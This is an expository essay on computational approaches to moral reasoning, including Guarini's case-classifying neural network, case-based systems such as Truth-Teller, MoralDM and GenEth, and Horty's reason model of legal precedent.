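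Guarini plotted the first 14 components by drawing each case as a coloured cone. The position of the cone's base shows three components, and its width and height show two more. Another three determine where the tip points, and the remaining six set the colours of the base and the shell, three for each. The plot contains all 326 training and testing cases.

The first component separates the verdicts neatly, with impermissible cases on the right and permissible ones on the left. This is expected, because the network was trained to separate them. The arrangement within each group is more informative, because the training data didn't specify which cases were similar. The network learned the similarity space as a by-product of learning the verdicts. Guarini compares this with the way children come to recognise similarities that adults don't teach them in detail. The comparison makes it plausible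 that people could learn moral similarities indirectly, but it is not evidence that they do.

### Two ways of measuring distance

We need a measure of a case's distance from a group to say which group it resembles more. The simplest measure, the straight-line distance from the case to the group's mean (the average position of its members), ignores how spread out the group is. A man who is 15 centimetres taller than the group's average is more unusual among jockeys than among adults in general, because jockeys vary less in height.

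Mahalanobis distance takes the spread into account. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, we divide the distance along each dimension by the group's standard deviation in that dimension, a measure of how far its members typically lie from the mean. We then combine the results as in Pythagoras's theorem:

*d*(*x*) = √[((*x*₁ − *μ*₁)/*σ*₁)² + ((*x*₂ − *μ*₂)/*σ*₂)² + …]

Here *μ* is the mean and *σ* the standard deviation. The general formula also corrects for correlations between dimensions.

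Suppose a cluster P of permissible cases has mean (0,0) and standard deviations of 3 and 1 along the horizontal and vertical axes. A cluster I of impermissible cases has mean (5,0) and a standard deviation of 1 along both axes. A new case lies at (3,0).

| Distance of the new case | From P | From I |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis | 3/3 = 1 | 2/1 = 2 |

The new case is nearer to I in a straight line but nearer to P in Mahalanobis distance, because P is so spread out that a distance of 3 is not unusual for its members. If the output unit classifies every case above 2.5 on the first dimension as impermissible, it will classify the new case as impermissible even though, by Mahalanobis distance, the case is more like the permissible ones.

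### An impermissible case that resembles the permissible ones

Guarini found something similar in his network. He had trained it to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, as with the violinist, but not killing for the same purpose. All 4 training cases and all 33 testing cases that combined killing with freedom from an imposed burden came out as impermissible. (One passage of the *Topoi* article calls this output permissible, but that contradicts the article's own case counts.)

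Guarini describes a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and as a result avoids being bedridden for nine months and escapes an invasion of privacy. He suggests thinking of Jack as the fetus in a very difficult pregnancy resulting from rape. When he measured Mahalanobis distances, this case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

We would expect one feature of this case to count against the act and three to count in its favour, so it is especially likely to resemble the permissible cases. Killings with only one of the three favourable features might not lie so close to them. Guarini then writes about killings to escape a burden in general, but the distances he describes are for this case.

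In the toy example, the new case was nearer to P only because P was more spread out. If the network's permissible cases are more varied than its impermissible ones, an unusual killing could be closer to the permissible cases for the same reason. One could check this by measuring whether other unusual killings, such as a killing out of revenge with several consequences, also lie nearer to the permissible cases.

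### Which features count, and in which direction

Guarini explains the finding by contributory standards. On his reading, killing always counts towards impermissibility in the network and freedom from an imposed burden always counts towards permissibility, but how much they count varies. He tested each feature separately. When he gave the network "Jack kills Jill" or "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence, it returned "impermissible". To test the burden without the killing, he replaced the act with a dummy phrase, a vector that the network had never met in training:

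"Jill _____ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results."

The network classified this as permissible. The two results fit his reading well, but both tests have weaknesses. Guarini says that he never trained the network directly on cases like "Jack kills Jill", but these words also begin many longer cases, and subcase training sets desired outputs partway through a case. If the desired output after these words was −1, the test partly repeated the training. In the other test, the dummy phrase's vector was unfamiliar to the network, but its numbers still affected the hidden units. Repeating that test with many different dummies would show whether the verdict comes from the burden or from the particular dummy he chose.

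Guarini offers an explanation of how the features can count in these directions while the network still returns "impermissible" for a case that is closer to the permissible ones. The network's first set of connections produces the hidden values, and its second set turns them into an output. He suggests that freedom from the burden outweighs the killing at the hidden layer, while the killing outweighs the freedom at the output. With invented numbers, the killing might contribute −2 and the freedom +3 at the hidden layer, giving +1, but −5 and +3 at the output, giving −2. Only the sizes of the contributions change, not their directions, which a weak contributory standard allows.

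There may be a simpler explanation. The output unit multiplies each hidden value by a connection strength and adds the results, so its verdict depends only on where the case lies along one direction in the 24-dimensional space. Mahalanobis distance takes every direction into account. A killing could therefore lie on the impermissible side in the direction that determines the verdict, while resembling the permissible cases in many others. The case Guarini measured does lie on the impermissible side of the first principal component, which describes the hidden layer's values before the output unit combines them, so it is doubtful that the freedom outweighs the killing in the hidden layer. Guarini warns that Mahalanobis distance and distance along a single component can give conflicting results.

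On this simpler explanation, killing may still count against the act and freedom from a burden may still count in its favour, but we no longer have evidence that their relative weight changes between the two layers.

### The holist's reading

A holist could accept the results of both tests and still reject Guarini's interpretation. An ultra holist could say that killing and freedom from a burden each contribute when they occur separately, but not when they occur together.

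Guarini replies that if only indivisible wholes counted, it would be hard to explain why the parts of a case have such regular effects on its position. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally move a case to the right along the first component, and the more of these features a case has, the further right it lies. Self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering move it to the left. Among the permissible cases, freedom from an imposed burden and saving many innocent lives each raise a case's score on the fifth component, and cases with both features score higher still.

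He also considers whether the killings to escape a burden are closer to the permissible cases merely because most burden cases in the data were permissible, but only half were. The data contained 37 killings that freed someone from a burden, all impermissible, and 37 cases in which allowing a death did so, all permissible.

This answers the objection for the burden but not for the other features of the killing Guarini measured. In his chapter, Guarini says the case lies where it does because the network trained on many cases with its other features, including freedom from being bedridden and from an invasion of privacy, and many of those cases were permissible. So its position may depend partly on how often these consequences accompanied permissible acts. This may not be a defect, since a network has to learn from some set of cases, but a different selection of cases with the same verdicts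 might have placed the killing elsewhere.

Another objection is that Guarini's choice of Mahalanobis distance is arbitrary. He grants that other measures may give different results and says he knows of no empirical work on which measure people use for moral cases. But he argues that changing the measure would not help an ultra holist, who would struggle to explain degrees of similarity on any measure.

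Guarini makes a fairly strong case that ultra holism is wrong about this network. The case is much weaker as evidence about morality, because two of his choices favoured the result. He gave the network each feature as a separate vector, and the hidden units add up weighted inputs, so the design makes it easy for features to have regular effects of their own. He also chose the verdicts, and if these follow a pattern in which killing always counts against an act, a network that learns them well is likely to reflect it.

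A different set of verdicts could have produced a different network. Networks with a hidden layer can learn rules in which one feature's direction depends on another feature, like the earlier rule about driving on the left. An analysis of a network that had learned that rule would find no constant direction for driving on the left. To learn whether people's moral reasons have constant directions, we would therefore have to train networks on many people's verdicts about a much wider range of cases and see which patterns appear.

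The network bears on Dancy's claim about learning. Guarini observes that anyone who says we can learn right from wrong without generalities is making an empirical claim about how minds work or could work. The Moral Case Classifier learned without being given explicit moral rules, but what it learned seems to include general tendencies, so it is not an example of learning without generalities.

### How a similarity could change someone's mind

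Guarini thinks his network suggests how the violinist case can change someone's mind about abortion after rape. At first, a person classifies the two cases differently. But at some level she already represents the pregnancy as closer to the permissible cases, which gives her the intuition that it is like the violinist case. When someone presents the comparison, she notices that she is treating similar cases differently and can't explain why, so she revises one of her verdicts.

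The network completes only the first stage of this process. It classifies the cases differently and represents one as similar to cases with the opposite verdict, but it does not detect the mismatch. Guarini suggests that such a mismatch might help identify people who are open to changing their minds. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the similarity of many pairs of cases, building a similarity space for each person from the ratings, and then presenting Thomson's argument. If Guarini is right, people whose ratings place the pregnancy closer to the permissible cases should change their minds more often.

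Psychologists have objected that distances cannot capture the direction of a comparison. "This butcher is a surgeon" praises the butcher, whereas "this surgeon is a butcher" insults the surgeon, yet the distance between butcher and surgeon is the same in both. Arguments also have a direction. Thomson, for example, argues from the violinist to the pregnancy, not the reverse. Guarini replies that the direction may come from outside the similarity space, since people in a debate argue from cases they agree on to cases they dispute.

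He suggests that, for someone thinking alone, a mismatch could determine which case to reason from. If she classifies the pregnancy as impermissible but places it among permissible cases that include the violinist, she might reason from the violinist case to the pregnancy. This is a reasonable hypothesis about how people think, but it doesn't show that they should follow the similarity rather than the verdict. She might equally decide that she had given killing too little weight, which made the pregnancy seem too similar to the violinist case.

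Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner raise a different objection, that a single overall distance hides the respects in which two things are alike. Guarini answers that the separate components preserve this information. For instance, freedom from a burden affects the fifth component, while self-defence and the suffering of innocents affect others. He admits that his network does not deal with relations between relations, though he thinks a network of this type might learn to. Thomson's comparison may need such relations, because the important fact in both her cases is that somebody forced one person to sustain another. The network can represent only two people, Jack and Jill, so it cannot include a kidnapper or rapist as a third person who imposed the burden.

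### Implicit and explicit reasons

Guarini describes two "spaces of reasons". In the space of explicit reasons, people state considerations and argue about them. In the space of implicit reasons, considerations affect a quick, unreflective classification without anyone stating them. He calls the Moral Case Classifier a crude, toy-like approximation of the implicit space. The classifier cannot output its reasons, so Guarini had to test and analyse it to work out that killing counted against Jill's act.

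This distinction helps explain why moral arguments can surprise us. We may have a theory about which considerations guide our verdicts, then meet a case like the violinist that shows the theory is wrong. Guarini adds that attempts to make implicit standards explicit can fail, and that implicit standards and reflection may influence each other, with reflection changing which cases seem similar.

Guarini imagines passing the network's hidden values to a second process that reasons about them. This process could learn from the values how much each feature contributes and which groups of cases a new one resembles. He notes that machines and people may differ in their access to such a space of values. A program could read all 24 hidden values directly, whereas people have only an intuition that two cases are alike. But to persuade people, the program must give reasons they can follow. In a note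 to *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini writes that an account of similarity too long for people to survey could play no role in asking for and giving reasons.

The second process would have to make moral judgements as well as read the hidden values. In the 2006 experiment, the names Jack and Jill could affect the verdict, so a process that looked only for features with regular effects would list the names alongside killing and self-defence. To exclude them, it would have to judge that a name cannot make an act right or wrong. The hidden values don't contain that judgement, because they show only what influences the output, not what should influence it.

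### Features that nobody supplied

Another limit is that Guarini chose the features himself. The network does not have to infer from a story that the motive was revenge or that a burden was imposed, because each is supplied as a phrase in the input. Identifying these features is often the hardest part of judging a real case. For example, people may agree that killing in self-defence is permissible but disagree about whether Jill was defending herself.

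Guarini illustrates the difficulty with two cases: Jack rapes Jill, and Huey enslaves Dewey. The descriptions have no features in common, so a network that compares only stated features would find no similarity beyond the verdict. Yet both acts violate the victim's autonomy, the ability to live a self-directed life. Someone who knows that rape and slavery are wrong but lacks the concept of autonomy may also miss this similarity. Once she acquires the concept, the cases may suddenly seem much more alike.

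The network could learn about autonomy if Guarini redescribed all the relevant training cases and retrained it. But he doubts that people learn this way, because retraining takes time and people can suddenly come to see things differently. Alternatively, he could train the existing network further on a few new cases that mention autonomy, while a separate system inferred from other descriptions whether autonomy was at stake. He stresses how uncertain it is that this further training could be quick.

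Even this arrangement may be too simple. It assumes that we first decide whether an act violates someone's autonomy and then classify the act, but our verdict may also influence whether we think autonomy is at stake. It also assumes that situations come to us as sentences, although we often see or hear what is happening and have to decide which parts matter. Guarini doesn't think a single network could do all this. His has only 57 units, and he says it is not biologically plausible. He cites brain-imaging research suggesting that no single part of the brain handles everything relevant to moral classification, and he expects several classifiers, each with its own similarity space, would have to pass their results to a system that reasons about them.

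## Programs that compare recorded cases and draw principles from them

Casuistry judges hard moral cases by comparing them with cases people agree on. Suppose a doctor wonders whether to report an epileptic patient who keeps driving. She and her colleagues agree that a doctor should keep quiet about an embarrassing but harmless illness, and that she should speak up if a patient plans to kill someone. These are paradigm cases, one for each option, and she must decide which one the driver's case resembles more. The ethicist Carson Strong described the method in five steps in 1988. The reasoner identifies the relevant principles and duties, lists the available acts, works out how cases of this type can differ, finds a paradigm case in which each act would be justified, and decides which paradigm is closest to the new case. Several computer programs do parts of this. Some only identify what two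 cases have in common, while others infer a general principle from many cases.

### Comparing two dilemmas about telling the truth

Truth-Teller compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, say that Truth-Teller provides the kind of comparison that the last step of Strong's procedure needs, but does not implement the whole procedure. In one of their examples, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore this.

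The program takes as input a description of the people in each story, their relationships, their possible actions and the reasons for each action, rather than the story itself. For example, Victor's reasons for speaking up include his client's right to know about his inexperience, and his reasons for staying silent include financial gain. The program also has a list of about 80 relationships and a hierarchy of reasons, with fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm at the top.

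Truth-Teller begins by pairing the reasons in the two cases. It matches the client's right to know with Terry's reason to enforce the rules of the game because both fall under fairness, though they are different reasons. Terry's reason to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case.

It then compares the strength of the matched reasons. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it does better on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and support from a principle, and worse on none. The client's right to know is stronger than the reason to enforce the rules because a lawyer owes his client more trust and duty than a coach owes the opposing players. If one reason involved more trust and the other more altruism, neither would be stronger by the second test.

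Finally, the program selects which similarities and differences to present and writes them up in English. It outputs one argument that honesty has better support in Victor's case because of the client's trust, and another that honesty has better support in Terry's case, partly because of the children. It doesn't conclude that either man should tell the truth. When it compares Victor with Josh, whom a murderer asks for his next intended victim's address, it reports that the dilemmas are hard to compare because only Josh's involves a threat to life.

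One of Truth-Teller's arguments is doubtful. It treats the case for Victor telling the truth as weaker because he would also gain his client's goodwill. A selfish motive may make Victor less admirable, but it doesn't weaken the client's claim to be told the truth.

Five professional ethicists graded 20 of the program's comparisons, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates, along with two comparisons that people had written. They knew that some texts came from a program but not which ones. The average grades out of 10 were:

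| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller (20 texts) | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| People (2 texts) | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |

Two of the program's texts scored higher on all three measures than one of the human texts. But two human texts are a very small baseline, and their writers had not compared the same pairs of cases as the program, as McLaren and Ashley acknowledge. Several ethicists also complained that the program never analyzed hypothetical changes to a case. It could not assess, for instance, whether Victor's silence would be acceptable if an experienced colleague checked his work.

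Unlike Guarini's network, Truth-Teller can list reasons and show how they differ between cases, because people supplied the reasons and the rules for ranking them. The program itself finds which reasons correspond and where one case is stronger, which is useful to someone who has the facts but has missed a parallel.

### Principles defined by examples

McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, searches past decisions in engineering ethics. Given a new dilemma, it retrieves the cases and provisions of professional codes that may be relevant. People must first describe the cases in a restricted formal language.

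McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, explains why the program needs past cases as well as the codes. Principles are too abstract for anyone to define precisely enough to apply them deductively to the facts. But when experts justify a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts of the case. These links define the principle extensionally, meaning by its instances, as someone might define "primary colour" by pointing to red, yellow and blue.

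Suppose a code requires engineers to put public safety first but doesn't specify whether an engineer must report a defect that her client has asked her to keep confidential. If experts have cited the principle in ten earlier decisions, each time linking it to a confidential report of a structural fault, she can get a much better idea of what it requires from those decisions. Her defect may be less serious than the earlier ones, though, so the decisions don't settle her case. SIROCCO can show her the decisions, but she has to judge whether the difference matters.

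Leaving the verdict to a person fits McLaren's view of ethical reasoning. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, he notes that abstract ethical principles are hard to apply by formal deduction, so logicians' favourite tools are of little use. He adds that philosophers have proposed many ethical theories but have never agreed on which is best. In their paper, he and Ashley describe practical ethics as a field in which people must argue for their decisions but cannot prove them correct.

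These are good reasons for caution, but they don't rule out machine verdicts. A program could weigh reasons without deducing anything from a principle, as people do when they argue by analogy. And people who disagree about ethical theory may still agree about a particular case, as in Sunstein's "incompletely theorized judgments".

### Reaching a verdict by analogy

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai et al., 2008) presents MoralDM, a program that reaches verdicts on moral cases and is designed to model the choices people make in psychological experiments. In one experiment, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Sending it to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to redirect the convoy. Psychologists explain such choices by "sacred values", which people refuse to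 trade against other things. Someone who holds life sacred may refuse to cause 100 deaths even to prevent 1,000.

The researchers rewrite each scenario in simplified English, and a language system translates it into formal logic with some human help. MoralDM then adds up the consequences of each option. Redirecting the convoy saves 1,000 people and kills 100, so it gets a value of 900, and doing nothing gets −900. The program uses stored rules to check whether a sacred value is at stake. If none is, it picks the option with the higher total.

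If there is a sacred value, the program becomes less sensitive to the numbers. According to the paper, it treats two totals *A* and *B* as close when

|*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|),

and a sacred value increases *k*, which lies between 0 and 1. For example, totals of 10 and 4 differ by 6. They are not close if *k* is 0.3, because the limit is then 3, but they are close if *k* is 0.8, because the limit is 8. When the totals are close, MoralDM picks the option that doesn't violate the sacred value. It therefore leaves the convoy alone. (The convoy example doesn't fit the printed formula. Its totals differ by 1,800, and the limit can never exceed 900, so the program must have compared them in some other way.)

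A second part of the program compares the scenario with cases it has already solved. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, a model of analogy that matches relations between things rather than the things themselves. In one solved case, transferring funds for road safety would save 200 lives in one area and lose 50 in another, and the program had chosen not to transfer them. Redirecting the convoy corresponds to transferring the funds, because each saves a larger group and causes deaths in a smaller one, so the engine carries over the earlier choice to do nothing. If several solved cases are similar enough, MoralDM uses the choice made in most of them. If the analogy and the stored rules lead to different choices, MoralDM uses the one from the rules.

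MoralDM matched participants' answers in all 8 scenarios of one test and in 11 of 12 in another. In the second test, the rules alone matched 8 answers and analogy alone matched 11. The rules failed on four scenarios, in some cases because the program lacked relevant knowledge. For instance, its stored knowledge did not include the fact that land can be a sacred value to Israelis, so its rules failed on a scenario about settlements. Analogy filled such gaps in three of the four scenarios by comparing them with others, such as one about saving a nature preserve.

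These scores are less impressive compared with those of simpler methods. In the 8-scenario test, participants always chose the option with the lower total, so a program that did the same would also have matched them every time. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, avoided most of the scenarios available to them because the right answer in those was always to do nothing. If those include the 12 scenarios in the other test, a program that always answered "do nothing" would have scored 12, one more than MoralDM.

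Dehghani and colleagues also tested whether the analogy module improves with more solved cases. They gave it every possible selection from 8 solved cases and tested it on the remaining ones. As the number of solved cases rose from one to seven, the module gave more right answers and left fewer scenarios unanswered. The share of wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant, so there is no evidence that more cases reduced the module's mistakes.

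All these tests count the majority answer as correct. That makes sense for a model of human psychology, but not for a machine meant to act well. Olson, in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, objects that purely empirical systems must "get lucky" with ethical inputs to produce ethical outputs. If people chose to leave the convoy alone because the numbers confused them, MoralDM would still reproduce their choice.

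### Generalising from several cases

Someone who judges a new case by comparing it to a single earlier one can easily pick a misleading comparison. Blass and Forbus give the example of a bomb that is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. In one version, you can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In another, you can throw a guest onto the bomb. Most people accept the first act and reject the second, though each kills one person to save nine. The principle of double effect would explain this. It permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but forbids using harm as the means of preventing it. Someone who knew only the patio case would probably think of it when she read the other, because both involve bombs and restaurants, and would wrongly accept throwing the guest onto the bomb.

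Blass and Forbus extended MoralDM with a program that merges similar cases into generalisations. It records how often each fact occurs in the merged cases and ignores facts that are too rare. If it merges the patio case with one about a runaway trolley, the patio and the trolley become less important, and the generalisation keeps the shared facts that someone diverts a threat and kills one person as a side effect.

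They tested the program on eight scenarios in four easily confused pairs, like the two bombs. For each scenario, they trained it on every possible selection of the other seven. The baseline was an exhaustive search, which always finds the best match because it compares a new case with every stored one. Generalisations performed exactly as well as this search. With five or more training cases, generalisations did better than retrieving single cases, and with all seven they gave the right answer every time. With four or fewer, they had no clear advantage over retrieving single cases.

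Blass and Forbus write that the program followed the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly. This is true, but fixed rules had already worked out whether each act violated a protected value, whether it prevented another harm, and whether it used someone as a means. The researchers also labeled each training case with the right choice and a justification that listed these facts. The program therefore didn't have to learn that using someone as a means matters.

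The program also couldn't give a wrong answer. Before accepting an analogy, it checks whether the analogy implies anything known to be false about the new case, and if so, it tries another. If it compared the patio case with the one in which you throw a guest onto the bomb, it would presumably reject the analogy, because the justification for that case includes the claim that the victim is a means, which is false of the guest on the patio. If so, this check makes the moral distinction between the two cases, and the generalisations help the program find a suitable case sooner. That is useful, since nobody could search a lifetime of cases one by one. Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary, and all eight scenarios concern double effect.

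### Drawing a principle from six driving cases

GenEth goes further and produces an explicit principle. Anderson and Anderson (2014), a computer scientist and a philosopher, describe it in *GenEth* as a program that works out principles in a dialogue with ethicists. It followed MedEthEx, which advises on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminds patients to take their medication (*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, 2020).

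The Andersons' main example is a car that can take control from its driver. Five features matter: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. An ethicist gives each act a whole number for each feature, positive if the act satisfies the corresponding duty and negative if the act violates it. The ethicist also says which act is better. GenEth then subtracts the numbers of the worse act from those of the better one.

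For example, one driver keeps drifting in and out of his lane with nothing ahead. On the first three features, taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving him in control scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers taking control, and the difference is (0, 2, −2). In other words, the better act gains two points for staying in lane and loses two for autonomy. The six cases in the example give these differences:

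| Case | Better act | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver changes lane to avoid an object | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to a hospital with a passenger | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
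| 5. Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver fails to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a method for inferring general rules from positive and negative examples. Each row is a positive example, and reversing its signs gives a negative one, in which the worse act comes first. The principle is a set of minimum values for the differences. These start as low as possible, so the principle accepts everything, and GenEth then raises them until the principle excludes the negative examples.

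In case 1, the positive example is (0, 0, 2) and the negative one is (0, 0, −2). GenEth can separate them by raising the minimum for autonomy from −2 to −1. Under the revised principle, an act is preferable if its difference in autonomy is at least −1.

Case 2 doesn't fit this principle. Taking control is better there, although its difference in autonomy is −2. Worse, the principle accepts the negative example (0, −2, 2). GenEth excludes the negative example by also requiring a lane difference of at least −1, and it adds a second clause to let the positive example in:

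(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane ≥ 1.

Roughly, the car should respect the driver's choice unless taking control would keep it in its lane better. After all six cases, the principle has five clauses, and an act is preferable if it satisfies any of them:

1. lane ≥ 1
2. collision ≥ 1
3. harm ≥ 1
4. speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
5. lane, autonomy, speed and harm all ≥ −1

The third and fourth clauses together explain why the car should stop a driver who speeds for no reason but not one who is rushing to a hospital. The ethicist supplied the features, the numbers and the verdicts, but did not specify this exception. GenEth inferred from the labelled cases the thresholds, how the duties combine, and whether to maximise or minimise each feature.

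Her numbers already contain moral judgements, and some are surprising. The difference in harm is 4 when a vehicle might hit the driver from behind, but only 2 when the car is about to hit a person. This doesn't change the verdict in either case, but it could affect a later one.

GenEth can also help an ethicist notice what she has left out. If she gives two cases the same numbers but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in a feature she has not recorded, or in a degree that her scale is too coarse to show. Guarini's 2006 network could not do this. The ethicist must still find the difference herself, or realise that one of the verdicts was a mistake.

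### A different principle from the same cases

A principle can fit all the cases it came from and still fail on the next one. Suppose a driver swerves into an empty lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control would gain 2 points for lane, lose 2 for autonomy and lose 4 for harm, so the difference is (0, 2, −2, 0, −4). Taking control is preferable under the first clause, which depends only on the lane value. But leaving the driver alone is also preferable under the third clause. GenEth treats two acts as equally good if each is preferable to the other, so its principle ranks hitting the child as equal to avoiding her.

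This happens because GenEth looks for the most general principle that fits its cases. None of the six cases involved endangering someone by staying in lane, so the principle fit them without a minimum for harm in its first clause. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything a driving system might do and that more cases would refine the principle. Adding the case with the child would correct this particular mistake, but an ethicist would have to think of it first.

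A simpler principle fits the same six cases and gives the right answer in the case of the child. It weights collision, autonomy and speed at 1 each, and lane and harm at 2 each. The total for an act is the sum of each difference multiplied by its weight. The totals for the six cases are 2, 2, 4, 7, 2 and 2, all positive, which matches the ethicist's judgments. The total for taking control from the driver who avoids the child is 4 − 2 − 8 = −6, so the car should leave him in control.

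Anderson and Anderson say they proved in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture all the relations between duties. That may well be true of other sets of cases, and it would count against the strong conception of contributory standards, on which a feature always contributes the same amount. But fixed weights and GenEth's clauses both fit these six cases, and the two principles imply different verdicts about the child, so we can't infer the ethicist's reasons from the six verdicts alone.

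### Testing GenEth against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested principles for four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medication, asking patients to reconsider treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered 28 questions, and their answers matched those of the program, GenEth, in 123 of 140 instances, or 88 per cent. On each question, a majority agreed with the program.

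One of the five ethicists worked on the project, and she agreed with GenEth every time. Without her, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or about 85 per cent. GenEth had also trained on the cases in 60 per cent of the questions. It had to reproduce its training verdicts on these, so an ethicist's agreement shows that the ethicist shares those verdicts, not that GenEth generalises well. The test didn't compare GenEth with another program. Scoring the fixed weights on the questions GenEth hadn't trained on would show whether its more complicated principles are worth having.

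GenEth does explain its choices better than a neural network. It can identify the clause behind a choice and the recorded cases behind the clause. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that GenEth can also report how two options compared on each feature. So an engineer who asked why the car would steer back towards the child could trace the mistake to the clause about lanes, and from there to the case of the driver who drifted with nothing ahead. The explanation makes the error easier to correct, though it doesn't justify the choice.

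The principles can also control what a machine does. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) describes an agent that uses such a principle to rank its possible actions and choose the next one. A mistake in the principle then leads the machine to act wrongly, so it is important to know when such a machine should be allowed to decide.

### Acting only where ethicists agree

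Critics say that value judgements are relative to individuals or societies, so there could be no correct principle for a machine to follow. Anderson and Anderson reply that ethicists agree about many particular cases and about which features of those cases matter. They expect such agreement in many areas where autonomous machines are likely to work, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree.

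This limit on what to automate is reasonable. It would keep GenEth away from abortion but let it remind a patient to take her pills. Anderson and Anderson's test gives the policy some support, because the ethicists disagreed most about whether to press a patient to reconsider treatment, which the Andersons consider a less likely job for a machine.

However, a deployed machine can't always avoid a disputed decision. If ethicists disagree about whether a car should take control from its driver, the car must still do one or the other. Its designers could program it to do nothing in such cases, but that leaves the driver in charge, which is one of the disputed options. The policy therefore works best when people apply it before deploying a machine, though they may not foresee every dilemma it will meet.

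Ethicists can also agree and be wrong. Anderson and Anderson could answer that a machine has no better guide, and that GenEth at least makes disagreements easier to examine. It can show whether two ethicists see different features in a case, assign them different degrees or weigh them differently. A person who disagrees with the consensus can then say exactly which number or verdict she would change.

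### Letting a language model describe the cases

All these programs depend on people to identify the morally relevant features, which takes time and expertise. *ProEthica* (2026) describes a system that uses large language models for much of this work. The system helps professional ethics committees compare a new case with their codes and earlier decisions. It builds on McLaren's idea of defining principles through decided cases. The language models extract nine types of component from the text of a case, including the people's roles, their obligations, the principles involved, and the actions and events.

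This could make a large archive of decisions searchable without someone coding each case by hand, but it also introduces a new source of error. If the model fails to extract the fact that an engineer had promised confidentiality, the comparison may leave out the most important precedents, and a committee that sees only the extracted components may not notice. Researchers could test the model by giving it the facts of a case without the board's reasoning and checking whether it extracts the considerations that the board relied on. Collections that pair cases with expert opinions would be useful for this, such as the 51 research-ethics dilemmas that *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) uses to test language models.

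## Formal models of precedent: what decided cases require of the next one

Common-law courts, such as those in England and the United States, have to respect earlier decisions, or precedents, but keep some freedom to respond to new circumstances. Legal theorists have found it hard to explain how a precedent can constrain a court that has this freedom. The philosopher John Horty offers a mathematical explanation called the reason model of precedent. He thinks people also reason this way outside the law, so we may be able to use the model to work out what a collection of decided moral cases requires of a machine facing a new one. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO leave that question to a person, while GenEth answers it with a principle that can go far beyond its cases, as it did with the child in the road.

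Horty introduces the problem with a family in which the parents, Jo and Jack, have agreed to treat each other's decisions as precedents. Their daughter Emma, who is nine, asks Jo whether she can stay up and watch television. Emma has done her chores and her homework but hasn't finished her dinner, and Jo agrees because Emma is nine. The next day Emma's brother Max, who is twelve, asks Jack the same thing. Max has done his chores but hasn't finished his dinner or his homework, and Jack refuses because of the homework. The problem is to determine whether Jack has broken the agreement.

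He has if Jo laid down an exceptionless rule that children of nine or over can stay up. Many legal theorists would let Jack narrow Jo's rule by adding "unless they haven't done their homework". The philosopher Joseph Raz put two conditions on such changes. A later judge may only narrow the rule, and the narrower rule must still give the same outcomes in the earlier cases. Jack therefore couldn't limit the rule to children who have finished their dinner, because Emma hadn't finished hers.

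In Horty's model, Jack has to respect Jo's ranking of reasons rather than her rule. When Jo let Emma stay up because of her age, she ranked Emma's age above the unfinished dinner. She did not rank age against unfinished homework, because Emma had done hers. So Jack can refuse Max because of his homework but not his dinner. Horty shows that his model is equivalent to the rule-narrowing approach with Raz's two conditions.

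### Working out what a precedent requires

In the reason model, a decided case consists of the factors on each side, the outcome and the reason for it. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) writes this as (*s*, *X*, *x*), where *s* is the set of factors present, *X* is the reason and *x* is the outcome. The reason consists of factors in *s* that favour the outcome and that the judge considered sufficient for it despite all the factors against it.

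The decision ranks *X*, and any larger set of factors on the same side that includes *X*, above every set of opposing factors present in the case. A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks one set of factors both above and below another. If the collection is consistent, a new decision must keep it consistent.

For example, suppose we want to know when someone may break a promise, and four factors matter:

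- *k*₁: she made a promise.
- *k*₂: the promisee is relying on it.
- *m*₁: breaking it will save a life.
- *m*₂: the promisee would agree to her breaking it.

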